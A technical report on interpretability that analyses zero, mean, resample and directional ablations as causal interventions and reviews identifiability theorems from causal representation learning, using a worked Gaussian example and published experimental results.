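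For the same intervention and the same runs, the measured effect also depends on whether the researcher averages the output probabilities or the losses. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels. The classifier relies entirely on one component and always gives the correct label probability 1. If the two inputs are equally common, resampling that component inserts the right activation half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Averaging the output probabilities gives 50% for each label, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Averaging the losses gives infinity, because the classifier assigns zero probability to the correct label in half the runs.

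### One source input or many

Researchers often patch in an activation from an input they have chosen rather than drawn at random. If they use the same source input for every run, the new value is a constant. For example, patching z2 from an input with z1 = 2 and z2 = 3 sets z2 to 3 every time, which here matches mean ablation. If they draw a new source input for each run, the new value has a distribution, and the patch is a stochastic hard intervention.

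A researcher can't tell from a single run of a resample ablation whether it belongs to a constant or a stochastic hard intervention. McGrath and colleagues write the effect of resampling as an average of the effects of do(z = c), weighted by how often each value c occurs. Someone who patches from the same 15 source prompts on every input could therefore store the results as 15 datasets, each from a constant hard intervention, or pool them into one dataset from a stochastic hard intervention. An environment is one dataset under one fixed intervention, so the researcher has to choose how to group the results before applying a theorem.

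A third option is to pair each input with its own source. In one standard task, a prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just before naming the person to whom Mary gave an apple. GPT-2 fills in "John". The paired prompt replaces the names with random others and keeps the rest of the sentence. The activation from the paired prompt is then independent of the original names but still reflects the rest of the sentence. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* classifies this as a partial ablation. As an intervention, it is soft if the causal model includes the rest of the sentence among the activation's causes, and stochastic hard if it includes only the names. Averaging the activations over all the paired prompts gives a constant again.

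An ablation that edits two components can take their new values from the same other input or from separate ones. If z1 and z2 both come from the same input, they keep their correlation of 0.71 and their joint distribution is unchanged. The intervention is then undetectable from those two variables alone, although their relation to the rest of the network has changed. If they come from separate inputs, the correlation falls to zero. Redwood Research's algorithm uses a shared source for all the supposedly unimportant components that feed into the same later component.

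### Means that depend on position or template

The same mean ablation can be a hard or a soft intervention, depending on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation at each position t in the text with μ_t, the average activation at that position.

When mean ablation uses a separate mean for each token position, the kind of intervention depends on the causal graph. If each case in the dataset is one token and position is among the causes of its activation, the new value depends on a cause, so the intervention is soft. If the activations at different positions are treated as separate variables, each is set to its own constant, so the edit is a constant hard intervention on all of them at once. The code can be the same in both cases. Editing and studying only the tenth token is a constant hard intervention on a single variable. The same reasoning applies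 to a separate mean for each prompt template.

Finer grouping preserves more of the original dependence, and when a group contains only one prompt, the edit does nothing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* encounters this problem with prompts of different lengths. The longest prompt may be the only one that reaches its last position, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. The paper avoids this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

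Resampling has a milder version of the same problem, because the inserted activation depends slightly on the length of the current prompt. The source prompt is drawn independently, but the paper keeps only its first tokens if it is longer than the current prompt and adds padding at the start if it is shorter.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the result of an ablation can depend on whether it preserves positional information. The paper uses a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position. Resampling preserves this information, since positions are the same in every input, but zero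 ablation destroys it. The connection therefore appears to be part of the mechanism under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Three automated search methods based on resampling had seemed to fail on this model because they were compared with a reference answer that assumed zero ablation. With a reference answer based on resampling, all three recovered the mechanism perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task.

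They also point out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the inputs used. For example, one of the datasets in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* has a single sentence template, about an event that began in one year and ended in another. An independent draw from this dataset changes the event and the years but keeps the rest of the sentence. Within that dataset, this is a stochastic hard intervention. In a wider population of texts, where the template would vary and influence the activation, choosing a source with the same template as the original input would make the intervention soft.

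### Resampling from matched inputs

Redwood Research's method uses both matched and unmatched resampling. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which intermediate quantities the network computes and which components compute them. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each component's activation with its activation on another input. That input must give the same value to the quantity the component supposedly computes, but it can be any input if the component is supposedly irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

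In one example, the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and that component C is irrelevant. The researcher can exchange A's activations between an input that starts with 5 and one that starts with 8, because both numbers are greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input, so the edit to C is a stochastic hard intervention. The edit to A is soft, because the new activation still depends on the first number, but only through whether it exceeds 3.

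The matched property determines how soft such an edit is. In the running example, unmatched resampling reduces the correlation between z1 and z2 to zero, and matching on the side of z1 brings it back to 0.45. If the researcher matches on the exact value of z1, the new z2 is z1 plus a fresh draw of the noise. The correlation then returns to 0.71, and the joint distribution is the same as without an edit. So matching on all of a variable's causes gives no intervention at the level of distributions, even though z2 changes on individual runs. Matching on something unrelated to the causes, such as a coin toss recorded with each input, leaves the intervention stochastic hard.

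### Removing one direction

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along some direction. With v a vector of length 1, the edit is

h̃ = h − (h·v)v

Zero-ablating a direction v sets the activation's coordinate along v to zero on every input, which is a constant hard intervention on that coordinate. It is a soft intervention on the full activation vector, because the components perpendicular to v still depend on the input.

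Geiger and colleagues explain how one edit can fit both descriptions. Replacing a variable's entire rule cannot isolate a quantity that is spread over several variables, so they also allow edits that build a new rule out of the old one. Their example is an edit that fixes one digit of a whole number. Setting the tens digit of 345 to 7 gives 375. The new number depends on the old one, but if each digit is its own variable, the edit is an ordinary hard intervention on the tens digit.

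Edits must have two properties to behave like hard interventions under some choice of variables. Edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same variable must override the first. Setting a coordinate to 0 and then to 3 is the same as setting it to 3, so setting a coordinate satisfies the second property. Shifts do not, because adding 2 and then 3 adds 5 rather than 3. Therefore, no change of variables can turn a family of shifts into hard interventions.

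Directional ablations can fail the first property when the directions aren't perpendicular. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) and then the direction (1, 1) from (h2, h3) = (5, 4) gives (−2, 2), but removing them in the opposite order gives (0, −0.5). So these two directions cannot serve as separate variables that each projection sets to zero.

A hard intervention on a coordinate may also be a soft one on the latent variable it was supposed to remove. In the running example, raising z2 moves the activations along (1, 1, 0), so this looks like the direction to ablate. Projecting it out of (9, 5, 4) gives (2, −2, 4), which lies on the plane of natural activations and corresponds to z1 = 4 and z2 = −2. For a general input, the edit sets z2 to −z1/2. This makes z2 an exact function of z1, with a correlation of −1, instead of cutting its dependence on z1.

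This happens because z1 also contributes to the coordinate along (1, 1, 0), which is proportional to z1 + 2·z2. To set z2 to zero, the researcher has to read its value from h2 and subtract that multiple of (1, 1, 0), which turns (9, 5, 4) into (4, 0, 4). The researcher therefore needs to know both the direction in which z2 moves the activations and how to read z2 without including z1.

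## What can zero and mean ablation identify?

Zero and mean ablation both give a quantity the same value on every input. If that quantity is a latent variable, the ablation is a constant hard intervention. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an analyst who has natural data, plus one dataset in which some latent variable is constant, can recover that variable up to scaling and an added constant. The main condition is that the mixing function is a polynomial.

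### Recovery up to an affine map

Suppose each observed number is a polynomial of degree at most p in the latent variables. Then f(z) = G·m(z), where m(z) lists all products of latent variables up to degree p (1, z1, z2, z1², z1·z2 and so on) and G is a matrix of coefficients. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the columns of G are linearly independent, which makes f injective. They also assume that the support of z has a non-empty interior, meaning that it contains a small ball in which each latent variable can change slightly while the others stay fixed.

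The analyst trains an autoencoder that reconstructs x perfectly. The decoder must also be a polynomial of degree p, with its own coefficient matrix H, but the encoder can be any function whose set of outputs contains a ball. Then the encoder's output is ẑ = Az + c for some invertible matrix A (Theorem 1).

The proof compares degrees. With one latent variable and p = 2, perfect reconstruction means

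H·(1, ẑ, ẑ²) = G·(1, z, z²)

Because the columns of G are independent, we can solve for z and z² separately, and each is a polynomial in ẑ of degree at most 2. If the polynomial for z contained ẑ², then z² would contain ẑ⁴, which exceeds that degree. So z is a linear function of ẑ plus a constant. The general proof uses the same comparison with the p-th power of each latent variable.

This comparison works only if the equation holds on a whole ball of values, because two polynomials that agree on a ball have the same terms, while two that agree only at isolated points may not. If z is always 0 or 1, then z² = z, so polynomials of different degrees can take the same values. Interpretability researchers study many yes-or-no properties, such as whether a noun is plural, and the theorem doesn't cover latent variables of this type.

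The condition on G also limits the number of latent variables, because the layer needs at least as many dimensions as m(z) has entries. By this report's count, a layer with 4,096 dimensions allows at most 89 latent variables at degree 2 and 27 at degree 3. Ahuja and colleagues relax the limit for sparse polynomials by counting only the terms that occur. They also show that if f is close to a polynomial, ẑ is close to affine, under further conditions that include a wide range for the latent variables.

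### Isolating the constant variable

Now add a dataset in which z_i has the same value c in every case. The analyst looks for an autoencoder with some coordinate ẑ_k that is constant on this dataset, without needing to know which latent variable the experiment fixed or at what value. Theorem 2 is that ẑ_k must then be a multiple of z_i plus a constant. The proof is short:

1. By the affine result, ẑ_k = a·z_i + b·z_rest + a constant, where z_rest contains the other latent variables and b their coefficients.
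2. On the new dataset, both ẑ_k and z_i are constant, so b·z_rest is constant too.
3. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the support of z_rest on this dataset has a non-empty interior. Take a point inside it and raise one variable z_j by a small amount θ. The new point is still in the support, and b·z_rest has changed by b_j·θ. Since b·z_rest is constant, b_j = 0.
4. The same holds for every other variable in z_rest, which leaves ẑ_k = a·z_i + a constant. The number a is not zero, because A is invertible.

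With one such dataset per latent variable, the analyst recovers all of them up to permutation, scaling and shift.

In the running example, suppose a later layer computes y = (h1 + h3, h2) and the analyst sees only y. On natural inputs, y = (2·z1 + z2, z2). Because the mixing is linear, the analyst can look directly for a readout, a weighted sum of y1 and y2, that is constant on the new dataset.

| Dataset | y | Constant readout | Its value on natural inputs |
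| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z2 set to 0 | (2·z1, 0) | y2 | z2 |
| z2 set to its mean, 3 | (2·z1 + 3, 3) | y2 | z2 |
| natural cases where z2 happens to be 0 | (2·z1, 0) | y2 | z2 |
| z1 set to 0, z2 recomputed | (e, e) | y1 − y2 | 2·z1 |
| z1 set to 0, z2 kept | (z2, z2) | y1 − y2 | 2·z1 |
| h3 set to 0 | (z1 + z2, z2) | none | – |

### What does and doesn't matter for an ablation

Zero and mean ablation of z2 lead to the same readout. The proof works for any constant, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the mean to zero. Researchers may still have other reasons to prefer one when they measure the size of an effect.

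Propagation doesn't matter either. Theorem 2 allows any distribution for the other variables whose support has a non-empty interior. That condition holds whether or not z2 responds to the change in z1, and the readout is y1 − y2 in both cases.

However, the theorem recovers only the variables, not the arrows between them. Suppose the analyst has recovered z1 and z2 and compares z2 with and without z1 set to 0. If the edit propagates, the mean of z2 falls from 3 to 0 and its variance from 2 to 1, so the analyst correctly infers that z1 affects z2. If the edit stays within the layer, the distribution of z2 doesn't change, so the analyst wrongly infers that z1 has no effect on it.

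The theorem doesn't require an intervention. Ahuja and colleagues note that it also covers data selected for a fixed value, such as images with one particular background colour. In the example, selecting the cases where z2 is 0 also changes the distribution of z1, but the readout is still y2. A researcher could therefore apply the theorem to prompts that share one value of a concept.

The ablation in the last row of the table fails. No readout is constant when h3 is 0, because z1 still reaches y1 through h1. If the later layer satisfies the theorem's conditions, we can detect such failures by checking its readouts. If none of them is constant under an ablation, the ablation did not fix a latent variable.

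Passing the check does not show whether z2 or e is the real second variable, because the method returns whatever quantity the experiment fixed. If the experiment had fixed e instead of z2, the constant readout would have been y1 − 3·y2, which is −2·e on natural inputs.

### Experiments with polynomial mixing

Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 6 or 10 latent variables, polynomial mixing functions of degree 2 or 3, and 200 observed dimensions. For each latent variable, they made a dataset with that variable set to 2.0. After training the autoencoder, they fitted a linear map for each variable that turned the codes from its dataset into a constant. They then computed the MCC on natural data only, so the scores measure how well the recovered coordinates track the latent variables when none of them is fixed.

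In the easiest setting, with six independent variables and degree 2, the second step raised the MCC from 69.1 to 100.0. In the hardest setting, with ten variables in a densely connected causal graph and degree 3, it raised the MCC from 70.1 to 97.2. The final MCC was at least 95.3 in every polynomial setting.

The hardest setting violates the condition on G. Ten variables at degree 3 give 286 products, more than the 200 observed dimensions, so the columns of G cannot be linearly independent. The high score there suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary in practice.

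These experiments gave the decoder the correct polynomial degree. With an ordinary neural network as the decoder, the MCC was 99.1 in the easiest setting and 81.8 in the hardest. The lowest score was 76.6, for ten variables in a sparser graph. These scores are probably the better guide for interpretability, since nobody knows a polynomial form for the later layers of a language model.

### Smooth networks need many constants

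Without the polynomial assumption, setting z_i to a single constant c ensures only that ẑ_k does not vary with the other variables on the slice where z_i = c. Away from the slice, ẑ_k could depend on anything. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with a representation that equals the true one on the slice and follows an arbitrary invertible map elsewhere.

More constants give more slices. Theorem 7 covers any smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse and assumes that the second derivatives of the map from z to ẑ are at most L. On a slice, ẑ_k does not depend on the other variables, so its sensitivity to them elsewhere is at most L times the distance to the nearest slice. To keep that sensitivity below ε, every value that z_i takes must therefore lie within ε/L of one of the constants. The analyst then recovers approximately an invertible function of z_i, which may distort its values.

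Ahuja and colleagues give a formula for the number of constants needed if an experimenter draws them at random. For example, if z_i has a range of length 1, the draws are uniform over it, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 117 constants for a 95% chance of success. If the constants are evenly spaced instead, five are enough to put every value within 0.1 of a slice.

By this standard, zero ablation and mean ablation each give one slice, so a study that runs both has two, which is still far from a grid. Theorem 7 also requires the other variables to have the same support in every dataset as they do naturally. An edit within a layer meets this condition because it leaves the other variables unchanged, but an intervention that propagates may not meet it.

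The image experiments use a non-polynomial mixing function. Ahuja and colleagues rendered images of two balls and fixed each of the balls' four coordinates at between one and nine values. In the linear causal model, the first ball's position determines whether each coordinate of the second ball falls in the lower or upper half of its range.

| Constants per variable | MCC, independent coordinates | MCC, linear causal model | MCC, nonlinear causal model |
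| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

The scores with a single constant are low partly because of the method. For images, the second step fits a neural network instead of a linear map, and the network can produce a constant on one dataset by giving the same output for every image. This shortcut fails with several constants.

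The scores level off well below 100 after five to seven constants. One possible reason is that the constants ranged only from 0.25 to 0.75, while the first ball's coordinates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so extra constants didn't help with values near the edges. The autoencoder may also have lost information. Every row used the same autoencoder, trained only on natural images, and a linear regression between its codes and the true coordinates gave an R² of 0.78 to 0.91.

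### A counterexample with Gaussian latent variables

Buchholz and colleagues assume that the latent variables are Gaussian with linear causal relations, and they allow any smooth injective mixing function. Their Lemma 8 shows that, even under these assumptions about the latent variables, recovering them up to a linear map is impossible in general if the interventions are constant. With linear mixing, they don't need to exclude constant interventions.

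The running example shows how this can happen (the construction is the report's own). Let u = z1 − 3. Then u and e are independent standard normals, so the density at a point (u, e) depends only on its distance r from the origin. Setting z1 to 0 puts all the data on the line u = −3, whose closest point to the origin is at distance 3. Setting z2 to 0 puts all the data on the line u + e = −3, whose closest point is at distance 2.12.

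We can build a rival model by rotating the points around the origin. The angle is 90 degrees where r is at most 1.5, falls smoothly to zero as r goes from 1.5 to 2, and stays at zero further out. Rotation doesn't change r, so the rival's latent variables have the same Gaussian distribution. No point on either line moves, so the two ablation datasets are also the same. If the rival's mixing function undoes the rotation before applying f, the rival model reproduces all three datasets exactly.

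Yet the two models differ on most inputs. The usual input has z1 = 4 and z2 = 5, so u = 1 and e = 1. The rotation maps this to u = −1 and e = 1, so the rival assigns this input z1 = 2 and z2 = 3. About 86% of natural inputs lie within a distance of 2, where the two models can differ.

This particular rotation fails for mean ablation, because the lines for z1 = 3 and z2 = 3 pass through the origin. But a rival could instead move points around loops inside a smaller disc that avoids both lines, at speeds that keep the density unchanged. Any finite number of constants leaves such gaps between the lines, but the gaps shrink as the number grows, which fits with the approximate recovery in Theorem 7. A stochastic hard intervention with a Gaussian distribution leaves no gaps because its data spread over the whole plane, and Buchholz and colleagues prove recovery for interventions of that type.

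The polynomial assumption rules out counterexamples of this kind, because a polynomial that equals f outside the disc equals f everywhere. The assumption lets an analyst extend what they learn from data on one slice to the rest of the space. There is little reason to believe it holds exactly for a language model, so the approximate result with many constants seems more relevant.

### Ablating several variables at once

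Theorem 2 requires the ablation to fix a single latent variable, but ablating a whole attention head sets many numbers at once. The result for linear mixing in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* covers environments that fix several latent variables at constants. It doesn't require natural data or a list of which variables each environment fixed, but it does require that no latent variable be an exact function of its parents.

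The crucial condition is that, for any two latent variables, some environment must fix the first while leaving the second free, and another must do the reverse. Single-node interventions on every variable satisfy this, but so do many interventions on overlapping sets of variables. In the paper's three-variable example, one environment fixes z1 and z2, another fixes z1 and z3, and the third fixes z2 and z3.

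To recover the variables, the analyst searches for the set of linear readouts of which the fewest vary per environment, on average. This works because a weighted sum of latent variables is constant only if the environment fixes every variable in the sum. If an environment fixes z1 but not z2, a readout that mixes the two varies, while a pure readout of z1 is constant. In the example, only one of the true variables varies in each environment, but after a typical linear mixing all three coordinates vary in every environment. The paper proves that any set of readouts whose average count is as low as that of the true variables equals them up to permutation and scaling.

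If two variables z1 and z2 are always fixed together, the method cannot separate them, because z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 are then constant exactly as often as z1 and z2. The paper conjectures that the analyst could still recover blocks of variables.

This is a serious limitation for component ablations. Suppose the latent variables are the coordinates of each attention head's output. Ablating a head fixes all of its coordinates, so ablations of whole heads could at best separate one head from another, even if the researcher ablates heads in overlapping groups. To separate the coordinates within a head, the researcher would also have to ablate individual directions. If the latent variables are concepts that several heads carry, ablating one head doesn't fix them, just as ablating h3 doesn't fix z1.

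Multi-node interventions can be efficient when researchers can choose the sets freely. The paper shows that 2·⌈log₂ d⌉ environments are enough for d latent variables. One way is to number the variables in binary and use two environments per digit, one that fixes the variables with a 1 in that place and one that fixes those with a 0. For 1,000 variables, this takes 20 environments instead of 1,000.

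As with Theorem 2, the result still holds without propagation. The argument requires only that no weighted sum of the free variables is constant, and this remains true if they keep their natural values.

The experiments are encouraging but narrow, and the paper describes its algorithm as a proof of concept. The MCC, where 1 is perfect, was close to 1 for up to 30 latent variables, and it was 0.96 and 0.97 for two nonlinear causal models with six variables. The method needed about 100,000 samples per environment to separate the variables. Every environment fixed all the variables except one, which is more like ablating everything outside a single component than like the usual ablation of one head.

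### What a matching ablation study would look like

To use these theorems, a researcher would have to change the standard ablation study. Before running it, they would choose which directions at one layer to treat as latent variables. They would then set the coordinate along each direction to perhaps five to ten values, spread evenly over its natural range, while leaving the other coordinates unchanged. The mean could be one of these values, and so could zero if it falls within the range.

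For every setting, the researcher would run a large sample of inputs and save the full activation vector at a later layer. Ahuja and colleagues trained on 10,000 natural and 10,000 intervened cases in their polynomial experiments, and on 20,000 of each in their image experiments. The researcher would then train an autoencoder on the saved activations and look for a coordinate that is constant within each dataset. A good test would be whether that coordinate is also constant on new inputs, and at values of the edited coordinate absent from the training data.

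Such a study would have an advantage over most work in causal representation learning, because the researcher could read the true value of each edited coordinate on natural inputs and compute the MCC directly. But this also means there is little need to recover the coordinate, so the study would mainly test whether the theorems' assumptions, such as an injective map between the two layers, hold closely enough in a real network.

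Recovering a concept that nobody can read directly is harder, and selected prompts may be more promising for this than ablation. The researcher would collect texts that share exactly the same value of the concept, such as the same degree of formality, while everything else varies freely. Theorem 2 covers such a dataset without any edit to the network. The dataset would be difficult to build, though, because holding formality constant must not limit the texts to a narrow combination of topic, length and vocabulary.

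## What can resample ablation identify, and what is lost when it is only soft?

Resample ablation is a stochastic hard intervention, and theorems about these interventions assume less about the mixing function than theorems about interventions that set a variable to a constant. Buchholz and colleagues prove that one stochastic hard intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover all of them, even if the mixing function is not a polynomial. But each intervention has to change the distribution of the latent variables, and resampling doesn't always change it.

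### Full recovery with Gaussian latent variables

Theorem 1 of Buchholz and colleagues has four conditions:

- The latent variables are Gaussian, and each is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise.
- The mixing function f is injective and smooth.
- Each environment changes the rule for one latent variable, and every variable is the target at least once.
- Every intervention is hard and changes the distribution of z.

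Any two models that fit all the datasets then agree up to permutation and scaling. The analyst also recovers the target of each intervention and the arrows between the variables. At least one intervention per variable is needed, even when the mixing is linear.

The proof compares how common each observation is in two datasets. The density of x normally depends on f as well as z, because f stretches some regions and squeezes others. But f does this equally in both datasets, so its effect cancels in the ratio:

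p_new(x) / p_natural(x) = p_new(z) / p_natural(z), where x = f(z)

When a researcher resamples z2 in the running example, the log of the ratio is

½(z2 − z1)² − ¼(z2 − 3)² − 0.35

On the usual input, with z1 = 4 and z2 = 5, this comes to −0.85, so the observation is 0.43 times as common after resampling as before. An analyst who knows neither f nor z can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

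Now suppose a rival model with latent variables ẑ fits the same datasets. The argument that ẑ must be a linear function of z goes roughly as follows:

1. The log ratio is the same number in both models. Since the log of a Gaussian density is quadratic, a quadratic in z equals a quadratic in ẑ.
2. Take a variable ẑ1 that has no causes in the rival model. An intervention on it gives a log ratio that depends on ẑ1 alone. If the intervention changes the variance, then ẑ1², after a suitable shift of ẑ1, equals a quadratic in z.
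3. A continuous variable that takes every value can have a quadratic square only if it is linear in z, apart from a constant. For example, ẑ1² = z1² + z2² is impossible. ẑ1 would be plus or minus the distance from the origin, and it could not change sign along a path that avoids the origin, so it would never take both positive and negative values.
4. The same reasoning extends to the effects of ẑ1, then to their effects, until it covers every variable.

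An unknown linear mixing remains, and the hard interventions remove it. Suppose the analyst has recovered z1 and z2 + b·z1, with b unknown. In the dataset where z2 is resampled, z2 is independent of z1, so z2 + b·z1 is uncorrelated with z1 only if b = 0. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* uses this covariance test in its algorithm for linear mixing.

### Experiments, and the role of mean shifts

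Buchholz and colleagues turned the proof into a training method. They trained a neural network to distinguish natural from interventional samples, and gave its last layer the quadratic form that the theory predicts for the log ratio. The inputs to that layer are the estimated latent variables. For comparison, they trained a variational autoencoder, which keeps its codes close to a simple distribution.

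The synthetic data came from randomly initialised neural networks with three hidden layers and had 10,000 samples per environment. The ball images follow Ahuja and colleagues' setup.

| Data | MCC, contrastive method | MCC, variational autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 latent variables, 20 observed dimensions | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 5 latent variables, 100 observed dimensions | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 10 latent variables, 20 observed dimensions | 0.93 | 0.59 |
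| 10 latent variables, 100 observed dimensions | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| images of 2 balls | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| images of 5 balls | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| images of 10 balls | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The method also recovered most of the graph. In the first setting, its estimate differed from the true graph by 1.8 edges on average, compared with 10 for a graph with no edges.

Every intervention behind these scores also shifted the target's mean, which makes the scores less relevant to resample ablation. In the synthetic data, the shift was between one and two standard deviations of the noise. The theorem doesn't require a shift, but Buchholz and colleagues report that without one, training often fails to find the best solution. In a test with linear mixing that reproduced an earlier study's setup without shifts, the neural network version failed to recover the latent variables, while a version restricted to linear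 readouts reached an MCC of 0.90.

Resampling a variable from its own distribution leaves its mean unchanged, and training often fails in that case. Drawing the replacements from a dataset in which the variable has a different mean would avoid this problem.

### Weaker assumptions about the latent variables

Theorem 1 can fail without the Gaussian assumption. Buchholz and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two interventions that each widen one variable's range to between −3 and 3. A model in which one variable causes the other reproduces the data from both interventions and the data without intervention. They conjecture that the theorem can also fail for non-Gaussian variables with unlimited range.

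*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* drops the Gaussian assumption but requires linear mixing. Its Theorem 3 covers latent variables with almost any smooth causal relations, provided their density is positive everywhere. One stochastic hard intervention per variable is then enough to recover the graph, and the variables up to permutation and scaling. The theorem also requires that an intervention affect the target and each of its causes non-proportionally. Hard interventions always meet this condition when the noise is additive.

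The method is based on the score, the gradient of the log density. An intervention on one variable changes the score only in the coordinates of that variable and its direct causes. In the running example, the log ratio involves only z2 and its cause z1, and this would still be true if the model had a thousand other variables. The algorithm therefore searches for readouts that make the changes in the score as sparse as possible.

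For general mixing, the paper requires two hard interventions on each variable, with different new distributions. The two datasets produced by intervening on z2 then differ only in the distribution from which z2 is drawn, so the other factors cancel in their density ratio, which depends only on z2.

For instance, suppose the replacements for z2 have mean 3 in one dataset and mean 5 in another, with variance 2 in both. The log density ratio is then 4 − z2, so a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart would learn a readout of z2, whatever the mixing function.

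The paper has three versions of this result, and all of them recover each variable up to an invertible function. They require a smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, a density that is positive everywhere, and a ratio of the two new densities whose slope is nonzero almost everywhere. Any two different Gaussians satisfy the last condition.

- If the analyst knows which pairs of datasets share a target, the pairs are enough to recover the variables, and natural data are needed only for the graph (Theorem 4).
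- Without natural data, the analyst can still recover the graph if the noise is additive and direct causes remain statistically detectable (Theorem 5).
- If the pairs are unknown, natural data make it possible to find them. The slope condition then applies to the natural distribution too, so it must differ from both new ones (Theorem 6).

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* has a similar result. According to *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, that theorem uses two hard interventions per variable, with known pairs, and no natural data. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that causal dependencies don't cancel out in the data, and gives no algorithm for recovering the variables.

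An ablation study easily meets the pairing condition, since the researcher knows which component each run edited. But to make two interventions, the researcher would have to take replacements from different datasets, such as news articles in one set of runs and legal documents in another, because two samples from the same reference dataset don't count as two interventions.

### When resampling changes nothing

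The theorems with one intervention per variable require each intervention to change the distribution of z. Buchholz and colleagues state that a hard intervention on a variable without causes has to change that variable's mean or variance, because it has no dependence on other variables to remove.

Resampling z1 from its own distribution changes neither. If z2 then responds to the new z1, individual runs have different values, but the joint distribution is the same as in the natural data. Resampling from the natural dataset can never provide the required intervention on a variable without causes, and every causal graph without loops has at least one such variable.

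If the edit happens within one layer and z2 keeps its old value, the distribution does change, but in an unhelpful way.

| Dataset | Means of z1, z2 | Variances of z1, z2 | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| natural | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| z2 resampled | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| z1 resampled, z2 recomputed | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| z1 resampled, z2 kept | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0 |

Resampling z1 within the layer gives the same distribution as resampling z2, which is the product of their separate distributions. An analyst with both datasets effectively has two copies of one dataset, and two models with opposite causal directions fit it equally well (this analysis is the report's own). In one, z1 causes z2 and both interventions targeted z2. In the other, z2 causes z1 through the rule z1 = 1.5 + 0.5·z2 + noise of variance 0.5, and both interventions targeted z1.

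Knowing which variable each edit targets doesn't help determine how z1 and z2 are causally related. A researcher who resamples z2 and sees the covariance disappear would conclude that the edit cut an arrow from z1 to z2. Resampling z1 would likewise suggest an arrow from z2 to z1, so each variable would have to cause the other. The covariance disappears in both cases because resampling either variable would remove any correlation between them, including one that came from a shared cause earlier in the network.

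### What resampling within a layer can still recover

The analyst can still sometimes recover the variables themselves from these datasets. If the mixing is linear, a linear readout has the form a·z1 + b·z2. Its variance is a² + 2b² + 2ab on natural inputs and a² + 2b² after resampling. These are equal only if a or b is zero, so the only readouts whose variance doesn't change are z1 and z2, up to scale. With three or more variables, some mixtures also keep their variance, and the analyst would need further tests.

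If the mixing is nonlinear and there are two Gaussian variables, it is unclear whether one informative intervention is enough even for linear recovery. Buchholz and colleagues show that linear recovery can fail with two fewer interventions than variables, but they leave open the case of one fewer.

A different reference dataset makes an intervention on z1 possible. Suppose the researcher draws z1 from texts where its mean is 5. If the edit propagates to z2, the mean of z2 also rises to 5, the covariance stays at 1, and the edit meets the conditions of Theorem 1. If the edit doesn't propagate, z2 keeps its mean of 3 and becomes independent of z1, so the edit counts as a two-node intervention.

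Using two reference datasets per variable avoids this difficulty for the variables themselves. Suppose the researcher resamples z1 within the layer, first from texts where its mean is 3 and then from texts where its mean is 5, with variance 1 in both. In each dataset, z2 keeps its natural distribution and is independent of z1, so z2 cancels from the ratio. The log ratio is 8 − 2·z1, the same as it would be if z2 had responded.

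The argument for recovering the variables in Theorem 4 uses only these ratios, so it should carry over to edits within a layer. The argument for recovering the graph does not carry over, because it compares each intervention with the natural data. Paired resampling therefore looks like the most promising ablation for identifying latent variables under general mixing, though the later layers must still preserve enough information for the mapping to be invertible.

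*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* also includes a result researchers could use to test whether their edits behave like the interventions in the theorems. Intervening on two variables together changes the score by the sum of the changes from intervening on each separately. This also holds for the observed data, so an analyst can predict the effect of a joint intervention without recovering the latent variables.

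The corresponding log density ratios add up too. In the running example, resampling z1 within the layer makes the usual input 0.43 times as common, and so does resampling z2. If the log ratios added, resampling both from separate inputs would make it 0.43² ≈ 0.18 times as common. The actual figure is still 0.43, because the joint distribution is again the product of the separate ones. From a failure of this kind, the researcher could conclude that the edits don't behave like separate single-node interventions. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, since two variables that are already independent pass it trivially.

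### Soft resampling in the Gaussian setting

Matched resampling is a soft intervention. The proof still shows that ẑ is a linear function of z, but the linear mixing remains. Buchholz and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the analyst can recover the ancestor order, meaning which variables are direct or indirect causes of which others, if each intervention changes more than just the noise. Neither the full graph nor the individual variables are identifiable, even when the mixing is linear.

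The running example shows why. Suppose the researcher favours source inputs with a similar z1, so that z1 on the source input has a correlation of 0.5 with z1 on the current input. If both are jointly Gaussian, the edited variable follows the rule

z2 = 1.5 + 0.5·z1 + noise of variance 1.75

We can now replace z2 with w = z2 + b·z1 for some number b. On natural inputs, w = (1 + b)·z1 + e. After the edit, w = 1.5 + (0.5 + b)·z1 + noise. For almost any b, this is also a valid model in which z1 causes w and the intervention weakened, strengthened or reversed the effect, so the data can't determine b. The theory excludes only b = −1, because the intervention would then create an arrow from z1 to w where there was none.

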